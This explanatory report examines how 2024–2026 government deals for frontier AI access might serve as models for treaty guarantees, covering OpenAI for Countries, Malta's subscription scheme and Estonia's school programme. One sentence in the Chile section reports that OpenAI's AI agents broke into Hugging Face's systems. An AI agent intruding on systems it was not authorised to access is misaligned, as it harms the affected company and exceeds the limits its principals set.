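# Government deals for frontier AI access, 2024–2026, as models for treaty guarantees

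## What a treaty guarantee of AI access would have to contain

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies in the United States and China make them, and those two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Most other states depend on foreign suppliers. An access guarantee would be a binding promise that such a state can keep using frontier models on stated terms. No government has given one yet, but several proposals for international AI agreements rely on something like it. Between 2024 and 2026 governments signed many deals for models, chips and data centres, which show what suppliers have been willing to put in writing.

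### The bargain

Under the proposals, a state agrees not to build frontier AI of its own, lets others verify that it hasn't, and in return gets to use the AI they build. The usual precedent is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). States without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

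The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* points out that this wording creates duties as well as rights. But Article IV sets no quantity or price, names no supplier and provides no remedy. A government that cannot get a reactor may complain that others are not facilitating exchange, but it cannot claim that anyone owed it a reactor. The drafters were more exact in Article V, on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, which requires the charge for the devices to be "as low as possible" and to exclude research and development costs.

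*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the trade for AI. It discusses a "Grand Bargain" that would make access to AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. A state behind the frontier can fund a costly programme that will probably lose the race, or it can cut its own AI investment and take a share of what the leaders produce. The paper argues that the second option may be worth more to the state if the leaders' promise to share is credible. But it acknowledges that leading states could use access to coerce recipients, or could renege, leaving a recipient that had planned around the benefits more exposed than if it had never received them. It also notes that some models of AI competition suggest that sharing the technology itself narrows the gap enough to tempt a laggard into a race it would otherwise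 have avoided. Finally, it warns that a ban on developing competing models, which is what suppliers would receive in return for access under a forbearance treaty, could undermine a recipient's technological independence.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains one of the most concrete versions of such a guarantee, in a draft treaty. It is a research note, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Under the treaty, a US-led group of democracies would build AGI through a joint body modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not attack members and verifiably did not train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) without permission. In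 return, they would get cheap, restricted access to the models the project chose to release, trade in AI products, a tenth of the equity to divide among them, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A two-thirds vote would decide which countries were in good standing, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so no such decision could pass without it.

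*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a different kind of draft. It would prohibit everyone, including the leaders, from training AI above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require any cluster of AI chips larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Only parties could own or run such hardware. The paper suggests offering states "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" to encourage them to join, and the preamble, modelled on the NPT's, refers to preserving access to AI's benefits. But the benefit is mainly permission to keep running existing AI, so a party without chips would still have to find a seller.

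The difference between the two drafts matters because of timing. A state that forgoes frontier AI gives up its capability at once, by letting its teams and data centres go or never building them, whereas its suppliers provide access over time and can stop. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If that rate held, a state that abstained for five years would then face an entry cost some 30 to 500 times higher. A general halt would mostly remove this problem, because the frontier would stop moving. Under Forethought's plan, where the project goes on to superintelligence, the recipient's fallback gets worse every year, so it depends more on the guarantee.

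Sceptics of access guarantees can cite GPS, which the United States offered to the world while keeping the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think credibility is an even harder problem for AI, because private companies own the capability and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government. They still recommend negotiated access guarantees as one layer of protection, alongside running models domestically, open models and pooled regional capability. Because the recipient gives up nothing in their scheme, it can accept a guarantee that is only fairly reliable, whereas a state that had stopped its own AI development would need a more reliable one.

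Some designs do without a promise of access. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. States would then depend much less on any one supplier keeping its promises.

### How access arrives, and who can stop it

"Access" can mean several different things. The weakest form is the consumer subscription, an individual's account with an application such as ChatGPT. The company can close the account and decides which countries it serves. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic excluded Venezuela, while Google's Gemini did not. Enterprise seats are accounts that an organisation buys in bulk, with its own administrators and usually a negotiated contract. The contract may add notice periods or compensation, but the model still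 runs on machines the supplier controls.

An API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers, gives deeper access because ministries and firms can build services on it. If the supplier cuts off access, those services stop too. The supplier can do this by its own choice or because its home government orders it to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, disabling both models for every customer because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Digital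 Policy Alert dates the end of the directive to 30 June.

With in-country hosting, the model runs in a data centre in the recipient country. The host government physically controls the building, which protects it against a cut cable and gives it some leverage. But the supplier may still hold the keys to the model, and the exporting state controls the supply of new chips and can tighten that control quickly. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November 2026. The rule took effect four days later and also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, so whether a data centre in Malaysia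 needs a licence may depend on who owns it.

Forethought's draft would give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch for the project's data centres, to balance control over hosting. A partner could use it to punish the United States for seizing the project, but it would not keep anybody's service running.

Having a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the only form of access that nobody can end remotely. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, without its developer. But China, home to many of the best open models, could restrict the next generation. The open model may also be weaker. In tests from July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. A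 state would also need enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at a compact four bits each. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave unmonitored has 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, so a state could own a copy of Kimi K3 and still need a supervised facility to run it at a useful speed.

### From announcement to treaty

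Deals for the same access can differ greatly in legal force. An announcement, such as a press release or a joint appearance by a minister and a chief executive, binds no one. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of shared intentions, usually written to create no legal duties. It can still matter politically, and it often names the officials who will continue the talks.

A commercial contract is enforceable in court and is typically the first level of commitment to include figures, but the supplier's own government can still cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers who lost access in June 2026 usually had no contractual remedy, because a legal order caused the loss, not a failure by the provider.

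An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a given buyer abroad. It takes precedence over the sales contract because the state can block what the company has sold, but it promises the buyer very little. Until 2026, companies selling remote use of a model had good reason to think they needed no licence, because three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June directive departed from those opinions by treating access through an API as a controlled release. By the end of that month, a customer with employees in Canada had sued the United States, not Anthropic, to overturn the directive.

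In an intergovernmental agreement, the supplier's state makes the commitment, as it does in the agreements that US law requires before significant civil nuclear exports. A treaty that national legislatures ratify is the most solemn form and usually the hardest to undo, but any party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A more solemn form also does not ensure more precise terms, since Article IV of the NPT specifies less than an ordinary software order does.

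### Seven questions to put to a deal

Legal form is therefore only part of the test. A state that had given up its own frontier development would also need the treaty text to settle seven issues.

1. Which model? One scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has China receiving the previous generation of American models. That could be a reasonable deal, but it is a different one from access to the best. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June 2026, so a promise of "access to Anthropic's models" would have survived the suspension unbroken.
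2. How much? In January 2025 Google's free API for Gemini 1.5 Pro allowed 50 requests a day. That is access, and no government could run a tax office on it.
3. At what price? Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. "Cheap" needs a formula, perhaps one like Article V's, which leaves out research and development. For AI that exclusion would be worth a great deal, because development costs are so large.
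4. For how long? The term, and the notice before it ends, should bear some relation to the time the recipient would need to rebuild what it gave up. Three months would not be enough.
5. On what grounds may the supplier suspend? The June directive came without published criteria. Forethought's draft does list grounds, but one of them is "other aggressive action", which leaves a good deal to the voters.
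6. What happens if supply stops wrongly? Money is one remedy. Others might be a substitute supplier, the release of weights held by a third party, or the return of the recipient's freedom to train its own models.
7. Who is the guarantor, the party that answers for the promise? A company can answer for its own breakdowns and price rises. It cannot answer for an order from its government.

The deals of 2024 to 2026 are imperfect evidence on all seven, because none of them required the recipient to stop developing AI. The United Arab Emirates, which negotiated for American chips, was among the countries whose companies Dennis and colleagues described in January 2025 as pursuing frontier capabilities themselves. The deals show what suppliers will offer a customer in return for revenue, investment or a foothold in a market, but not what a supplier state would offer in return for another state's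 restraint. It might offer more, since it would gain security as well as sales. The recipient would also have to ask for more because, unlike a dissatisfied customer, a state bound by a forbearance treaty would have given up the option of trying to build its own model.

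## OpenAI for Countries and its national agreements

OpenAI has published something close to a standard offer for governments, called OpenAI for Countries. It launched the programme on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, the data-centre venture it had announced that January with Oracle and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025). It wanted ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase, and aimed the offer at states that would rather build on "democratic AI rails" than on an authoritarian alternative.

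### The offer of May 2025

The offer had five parts. The first was data centres inside the partner country, which would keep the country's data within its borders. OpenAI promised to "help build" them but did not commit to paying for them. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that participating countries would help fund the infrastructure.

The second part was a version of ChatGPT adapted for the country's citizens, for use in health care, education and public services. OpenAI did not state its price or say whether the government, the citizen or the company would pay.

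The third part was security work, which OpenAI would pay for. In a paper on its security terms released ten days later, OpenAI wrote that nobody would gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It would also carry out a risk evaluation before deploying each new model, because some advanced models might pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". So a country could pay for a data centre, host OpenAI's models in it and still not receive the newest one.

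The last two parts concerned investment. OpenAI and local investors would both put money into a national start-up fund, in proportions that OpenAI did not give. The partner country would also invest in expanding Stargate, which according to the security paper meant Stargate in the United States. A partner taking the whole package would therefore help pay for data centres in the United States as well as its own.

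OpenAI made the whole offer "in coordination with the US government", whose export controls help determine where OpenAI's technology can go. The first of the security paper's three guiding principles is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership", and the third is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A state that had agreed not to build frontier AI might accept both, since it would at least know that its supplier did not intend to help it catch up.

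Lehane told Axios that there would be no one-size-fits-all deal, and few partners seem to have taken the full package. The United Arab Emirates, the first to sign, agreed to host a cluster and invest in American sites, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The later announcements for Norway, Singapore and Chile mention no such investment.

### The menu under George Osborne

By January 2026 George Osborne, a former British chancellor, was running the programme, and he added offerings that a country could take up without building anything. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) lists six: education, start-up accelerators, AI skills certificates, health, protection against scams and cybercrime, and disaster relief. The education offering combines access to OpenAI's tools with teacher training and research on how AI affects learning. Others were less developed. The paper's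 example for disaster relief is a flood-warning partnership that OpenAI was still "exploring" with K-water, South Korea's national water authority.

Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, argued that most countries already have access to far more AI than they use, and that those slow to adopt it may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. His main evidence was a measure of how much reasoning ChatGPT does for each user. Heavy users use about seven times as much as typical ones, and leading countries use three times as much per person as lagging ones. The figures cover only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries are probably keener users than the average resident, which may partly explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest.

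If Osborne is right, a training course could help a ministry more today than a data centre would. But he assumes that supply will continue, and a state that had given up its own AI development could not count on that.

### What a country may adjust

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how far governments can change the national versions of ChatGPT that the company had promised. A partner gets the same global model as everyone else, with a local layer that can cover language, accent, tone, local law and cultural norms. In Estonia, where OpenAI was piloting a version for students, the layer also included the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

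The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. No partner may use the models for mass surveillance, persecution, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, or to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. In ChatGPT, localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where local law requires it to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, and must disclose any additions in the same way. OpenAI makes these promises about localisation for its own consumer products, and does not extend them in the same terms to software that a ministry builds through the API.

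Several of these limits protect citizens from their own government, and treaty negotiators might well want to keep them. But OpenAI writes the Model Spec and keeps revising it. Its staff consider feedback from people around the world, though partner governments have no vote. A guarantee of access would have to settle whether the supplier can unilaterally change the model's rules for a whole country.

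### Who has signed

OpenAI's January list has eleven countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Malta and Singapore followed in May 2026 and Chile in November, bringing the total to at least fourteen. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago take part only in the education programme.

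The arrangements called partnerships vary a good deal. In Germany, the software company SAP is to offer OpenAI's models to government agencies through its sovereign cloud. In Australia, a local firm, NEXTDC, is to build a A$7 billion campus where OpenAI's most advanced models could run onshore. In Argentina, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with a local company, Sur Energy, for a data centre in Patagonia. The government presented the project as a US$25 billion investment, but OpenAI did not plan to put in any money, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Chile's science minister later described her country as the first in Latin America to sign up, presumably not counting Argentina's letter.

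### Chile: an agreement to explore

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a three-page memorandum in California in November 2026, after Chile's foreign ministry reviewed it. Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026) carries the account by the newspaper *El Mercurio*, which obtained the text. The two sides will explore using products such as ChatGPT Edu and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in the Chilean state. They will also train civil servants and support start-ups. OpenAI's representatives will attend monthly working meetings with the science ministry.

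OpenAI's memorandum with Chile commits nobody to any investment, minimum purchase or infrastructure in the country, and any services need a separate contract. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the memorandum is non-binding and that the parties will agree later what each provides. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). OpenAI announced that a US Commerce Department export programme supports the partnership.

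The only firm result so far is a regular meeting. This has some value to OpenAI, which gets direct contact with the ministry before anyone has drafted a tender. Chile gets free training and can still buy from other companies. El Mostrador noted that this was the minister's second AI agreement in a week, so Chile may not be relying on OpenAI alone.

### Abu Dhabi: four agreements and a running pilot

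Two weeks earlier, on 2 November, OpenAI had signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to the official account reproduced in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). Three of the agreements involve Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42. Under one, the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's GPT models across its operations. Under another, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess risks. The third is a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42 to bring frontier models to government, businesses and schools across the Emirates.

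The fourth agreement is with the Abu Dhabi government and covers a system that was already in use when the parties signed. Officials have translated a set of regulations into a form software can process. OpenAI's models check applications for permits and certificates against those rules, and an official can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The first pilot, at the emirate's food safety authority, covers food imports. A senior official said the partnership had begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*), so the signing followed months of work.

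According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, the models run in data centres inside the Emirates, through a local service that OpenAI operates. As with other in-country hosting, Abu Dhabi controls the buildings, but it does not control the models if OpenAI's 2025 security terms still apply. Officials still make the final decision on each permit, so an interruption to the service would probably slow the food authority down without stopping it. The translated rules might also work with another company's model, although it is unclear from the official account who owns the rules.

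Abu Dhabi has a working system and an agreement with a set term and named users, while Chile has only agreed to develop a plan. One likely reason is bargaining power, since a customer that may also become a large shareholder can ask for more. The Emirates already host a Stargate site, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a US$20–30 billion OpenAI financing round at the time (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Most states that might join a forbearance treaty have bargaining power closer to Chile's.

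### Singapore: the supplier pays

In Singapore, by contrast, the money comes from OpenAI. When it launched OpenAI for Singapore on 19 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote of "a commitment of more than S$300 million" without specifying whose. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* makes clear that the commitment is OpenAI's. The centrepiece is an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States, with more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. Many of the staff will be engineers who work inside client organisations and adapt the models to those organisations' problems.

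The memorandum also covers workshops for small firms, a training camp for mid-career software engineers and access to Codex for technology workers in training. It shows that a company may pay to establish itself in a rich and well-organised market. But the S$300 million mostly gives Singapore people and skills, which would be useful with any supplier's models but do not secure the supply of OpenAI's.

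### Norway: a data centre without its first customer

Stargate Norway was to be the programme's first data centre in Europe. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The data-centre company Nscale would design and build the site, and expected to own it equally with the Norwegian investor Aker. The two firms would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access. OpenAI welcomed the chance to be an "initial offtaker", or early buyer, of the computing power. The Norwegian state was not a partner, and OpenAI said only that it would talk to officials about possible collaboration.

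The January 2026 report presented Stargate Norway as OpenAI's first European infrastructure deployment. By April, OpenAI had dropped out as a direct customer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never finalized an agreement with Nscale and that Microsoft had rented another 30,000 chips at the campus, on top of an earlier US$6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI had been expected to take about half the capacity. According to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, it now planned to lease computing power there through Microsoft, an arrangement it considered cheaper. OpenAI also did not go ahead with its British Stargate project, and Google took over Nscale's London data centre, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

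OpenAI broke no promise in Norway, because it had only welcomed an opportunity and was not obliged to take it. The chips are still going to Narvik, and Norwegian users may still get priority on some of them. But a state that had relied on the site for access to OpenAI's models would have found, nine months after the announcement, that the tenant had changed and that it had no say in the change.

### The seven questions applied

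Four of the seven questions from the previous section get at least a partial answer in the public accounts of these deals.

| | Chile | Singapore | Abu Dhabi | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Products to explore; no model version | Codex for training; no model version | GPT models; no version | None |
| How much? | Nothing fixed | Over 200 jobs; no volume of model use | No volume | 230 MW planned; OpenAI's share left open |
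| At what price? | First stage free, then separate contracts | No price for model use; OpenAI commits over S$300 million | No price | No price |
| For how long? | No term reported | "Next few years" for the jobs | Five years, for one agreement of four | No term |

The five-year term in Abu Dhabi is the most useful entry, but the official account does not specify whether it covers OpenAI's best model each year or only the models available in November 2026. The contracts may well specify this, along with prices and notice periods.

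None of the announcements covers the other three items: grounds for suspension, a remedy for lost access, and a guarantor. OpenAI has published grounds for suspension only for national security and law enforcement, where it reserves the right to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" after "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner. The company decides what counts as misalignment. No deal provides a remedy for lost access, such as compensation or a substitute supplier, and none has a guarantor. The US government helped to arrange several of these partnerships and supports Chile's through its export programme, but it has not promised any of the partners that it will let the service continue.

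### The argument about dependence

Criticism in Chile began within days. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who holds the country's national prize for applied sciences, asked in *El Mercurio* whether Chile wanted to depend technologically on "a company with so little ethics". California had just sued OpenAI over alleged security failures, after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reported a narrower concern from the researcher Claudia López, that future contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. Lincolao replied that the agreement involves no exchange of data, according to Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026).

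Lincolao and López can both be right. The memorandum gives OpenAI no access to state databases and leaves data-handling terms to later contracts. Chile is hardly dependent on OpenAI today, because it has bought nothing and is free to leave. Dependence would build as ministries train their staff on one company's tools and redesign their procedures around them. By the time Chile negotiated a large contract, changing supplier could already be expensive.

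OpenAI replies that only a few countries can develop frontier models, so the practical question for the rest is how to adapt the best ones available. This is a strong argument for using foreign AI, but a weaker one for accepting these terms. OpenAI compares AI with electricity, and when Malta joined the programme, Osborne said in an OpenAI statement that "intelligence is becoming a national utility". Governments usually require electricity companies to serve every customer in their area, regulate what they charge and limit when they may disconnect someone. OpenAI has accepted no comparable duty in the published terms of any of these partnerships.

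## National subscriptions and school programmes

Some governments have arranged AI access for citizens rather than ministries. A national subscription gives anyone who meets the conditions a personal account with a commercial AI product for a fixed time. A school programme provides accounts through the education system, usually with teacher training and privacy rules. Malta has the best-known national subscription, and Estonia has one of the best-documented school programmes.

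### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta's government announced the idea in October 2025, in its 2026 budget, apparently before it had chosen a supplier. Deputy prime minister Ian Borg then held meetings in Silicon Valley, and Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the public body that runs the scheme. The course opened on 16 May 2026, as the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) recounts.

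Malta's programme is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over who have an eID, the country's electronic identity account. Participants take a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English, which the MDIA developed with the University of Malta. Its three core modules cover the basics of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning. Those who pass the assessments choose between a year of ChatGPT Plus and a year of Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes Microsoft's Copilot assistant. OpenAI (2026) announced that citizens living abroad could also take part.

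The MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* describes the licence as personal, revocable and non-transferable, and free for 12 months from activation. The terms do not list grounds for revocation. The MDIA accepts no obligation "to renew, extend, or fund subsequent periods". Unless the government buys another year, the first users will lose their free accounts from May 2027 and will have to pay to continue.

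More than 29,000 people registered in the first seven weeks, and 15,839 of them finished the course and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. The second 16,000 completions took about four months, compared with seven weeks for the first. The government has not published how many chose OpenAI's product and how many chose Microsoft's.

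Malta's government has not published the price of its agreement with OpenAI. In October 2026 an opposition MP, Darren Carabott, asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to lay the agreement before parliament. Schembri refused, saying it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in private. His answer did not give the agreement's financial value or say what each side must do, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Maltese voters therefore cannot find out whether the agreement contains a longer commitment or a renewal price.

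If all 32,000 people who had finished by November chose ChatGPT Plus, a year of access for them would be worth about $7.7 million at the list price of $20 a month. This illustrates the scale and is not an estimate of what Malta paid. Those 32,000 people are 5.6 per cent of the population of about 574,250 given by Quartz (2026). If every resident took part, a year of access at the same price would come to about $138 million. The Next Web (2026) reached $130 million with a slightly lower population figure, and presumed that OpenAI was offering a deep discount or a subsidy.

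The course probably reduces the cost of the universal offer as well as teaching people something. After six months, only about one resident in eighteen had completed the steps to claim the offer.

### The Emirati reports, and a shorter offer in Malaysia

OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE in May 2025 promised only that the United Arab Emirates would enable ChatGPT nationwide. News reports at the time claimed that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus free, but the announcement did not mention Plus or a free subscription. People in the country could already open a free ChatGPT account.

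Later evidence also counts against the reports, though only indirectly. OpenAI called its deal with Malta "a world's first partnership", which would be an odd description if the Emirates had had the same thing for a year. The Emirates did join OpenAI's education programme in January 2026, but OpenAI reported no Emirati results when it reviewed the programme that May. Most likely, nobody delivered a national roll-out of Plus because nobody had promised one. "Nationwide" can mean that a product is available everywhere in a country, that the government buys it for everyone, or that officials use it. Only a government purchase for everyone would have been worth much to a resident who already had a free account.

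Malaysia's scheme shares the main features of Malta's on a smaller scale, whether or not it was copied. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim offered free subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). From 31 August 2026, young people who completed set courses on subjects such as AI safety and cloud computing could get three months of a mainstream AI product, according to TMTPost's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”*. Three months is long enough to try a product and perhaps to start depending on it. In October the government added another 100,000 places after a strong response, Abd. Halim (2026) reported in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*.

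### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia began with a school programme, AI Leap, which belongs to a public-private foundation. The state and the private sector each pay half the cost, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, reported that Estonia opened early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI became the main supplier in February 2025. Its deal covers API services and ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. OpenAI advertised "cost-effective pricing" for ChatGPT Edu but did not name a price.

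Estonia planned to start its school programme in September 2025 with 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, according to the Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Vocational schools and a new year of tenth-graders would join a year later, adding 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. An unsigned article, *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout*, puts the budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. The initial €3.2 million is about €139 for each of the 23,000 people in the first wave. A year of ChatGPT Plus would cost €276 at the monthly price in heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*, and the Estonian budget presumably also covers training.

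Estonia started with teachers. From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher could have premium accounts with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so the programme has had two suppliers from the start. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reported that 71 per cent of teachers had activated their accounts by March 2026, up from 59 per cent in December. Students get a separate learning app that runs on ChatGPT Edu. The ministry, Estonian researchers and OpenAI adapted the app for local schools. Estonia required that nobody use students' conversations to train the underlying model, and that the app be able to detect warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services.

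The students' access came later than planned. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. In an interview that month, the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform, according to Fintech Baltic. She expected the others to join over the summer. OpenAI may have counted everyone entitled to an account, which is a fair way to measure how many people were offered access but a poor way to measure how many received it.

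Demand for AI Leap seems strong among vocational schools. Its chief executive, Ivo Visak, knew of none that had not asked to join, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026) summarises AI Leap's first-year results alongside a report that OpenAI published in November 2026. In a survey of 828 teachers, 794 had used AI at work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week. Students who have tried the students' app are not yet impressed. Across 182 responses, average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, and the net promoter score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of detractors) was −27.5.

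### Education for Countries

OpenAI has turned this kind of arrangement into a programme called Education for Countries, part of its wider offer to governments. OpenAI (2026) launched it on 21 January, and the first eight members were Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Italy's member is its conference of university rectors, so at most seven members are governments. At launch, university students already had access to ChatGPT Edu, while secondary schools were to start with small pilots.

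Singapore joined in May 2026, when its education ministry was already trying AI tools from several companies. OpenAI agreed to support applications that the ministry and the government's technology agency build themselves, such as ones that help pupils learn their mother tongues. OpenAI also runs workshops for teachers. Singapore does more of the work itself than a country that only hands out accounts, and could presumably change supplier more easily.

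Most of the results OpenAI (2026) published that month measure use. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers had "engaged" with an assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 84,000 educators had completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about one per user per day. In an early survey of Slovak university educators, more than nine in ten reported higher productivity, with savings of around five hours a week. This saving is nearly three times the Estonian teachers' estimate, and both figures are self-reported. For Greece, OpenAI listed a start-up accelerator, which has little to do with schools.

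OpenAI promised a more rigorous evaluation in Estonia, where it is studying with the University of Tartu and Stanford University how AI affects learning among 20,000 students over time. It has committed to publishing the findings, but as of November 2026 the published material contained no measured learning outcomes. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its November report. According to Park's summary, OpenAI tells governments that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluation that a supplier cannot veto. By that standard, the May results provide little evidence of learning.

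Governments have set rules on how schools use the tools. According to the same OpenAI report, Greece decided in May 2026 that schools would join voluntarily, that trained teachers would supervise use and that no fully automated system could decide a student's grade. It also banned the profiling of students and teachers. These rules, like Estonia's two conditions, protect pupils from misuse of the product, but they give Greece no claim against OpenAI if the product becomes unavailable.

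### Access for citizens and capacity for the state

Suppliers evidently find mass access cheap enough to offer, at least to small countries. In May 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, so serving 32,000 Maltese would add about one user for every 28,000 existing ones. OpenAI also gains users who may pay once the free year ends. It is less clear whether OpenAI would do the same for a large country. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* calculates that a British version of the Maltese scheme would cost more than £10 billion at retail price. It also argues that a recurring fee to a foreign company would be politically harder to defend in Britain.

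The low cost of these programmes is encouraging for a treaty, but their terms are discouraging. Subscribers get a named product tier for 12 months in Malta and three months in Malaysia, and OpenAI can change which models that tier includes from month to month. The MDIA, the obvious body to guarantee the Maltese offer, has disclaimed any obligation after the first year. The real price may become clear only at renewal, as it may for US federal agencies that accepted AI at nominal prices.

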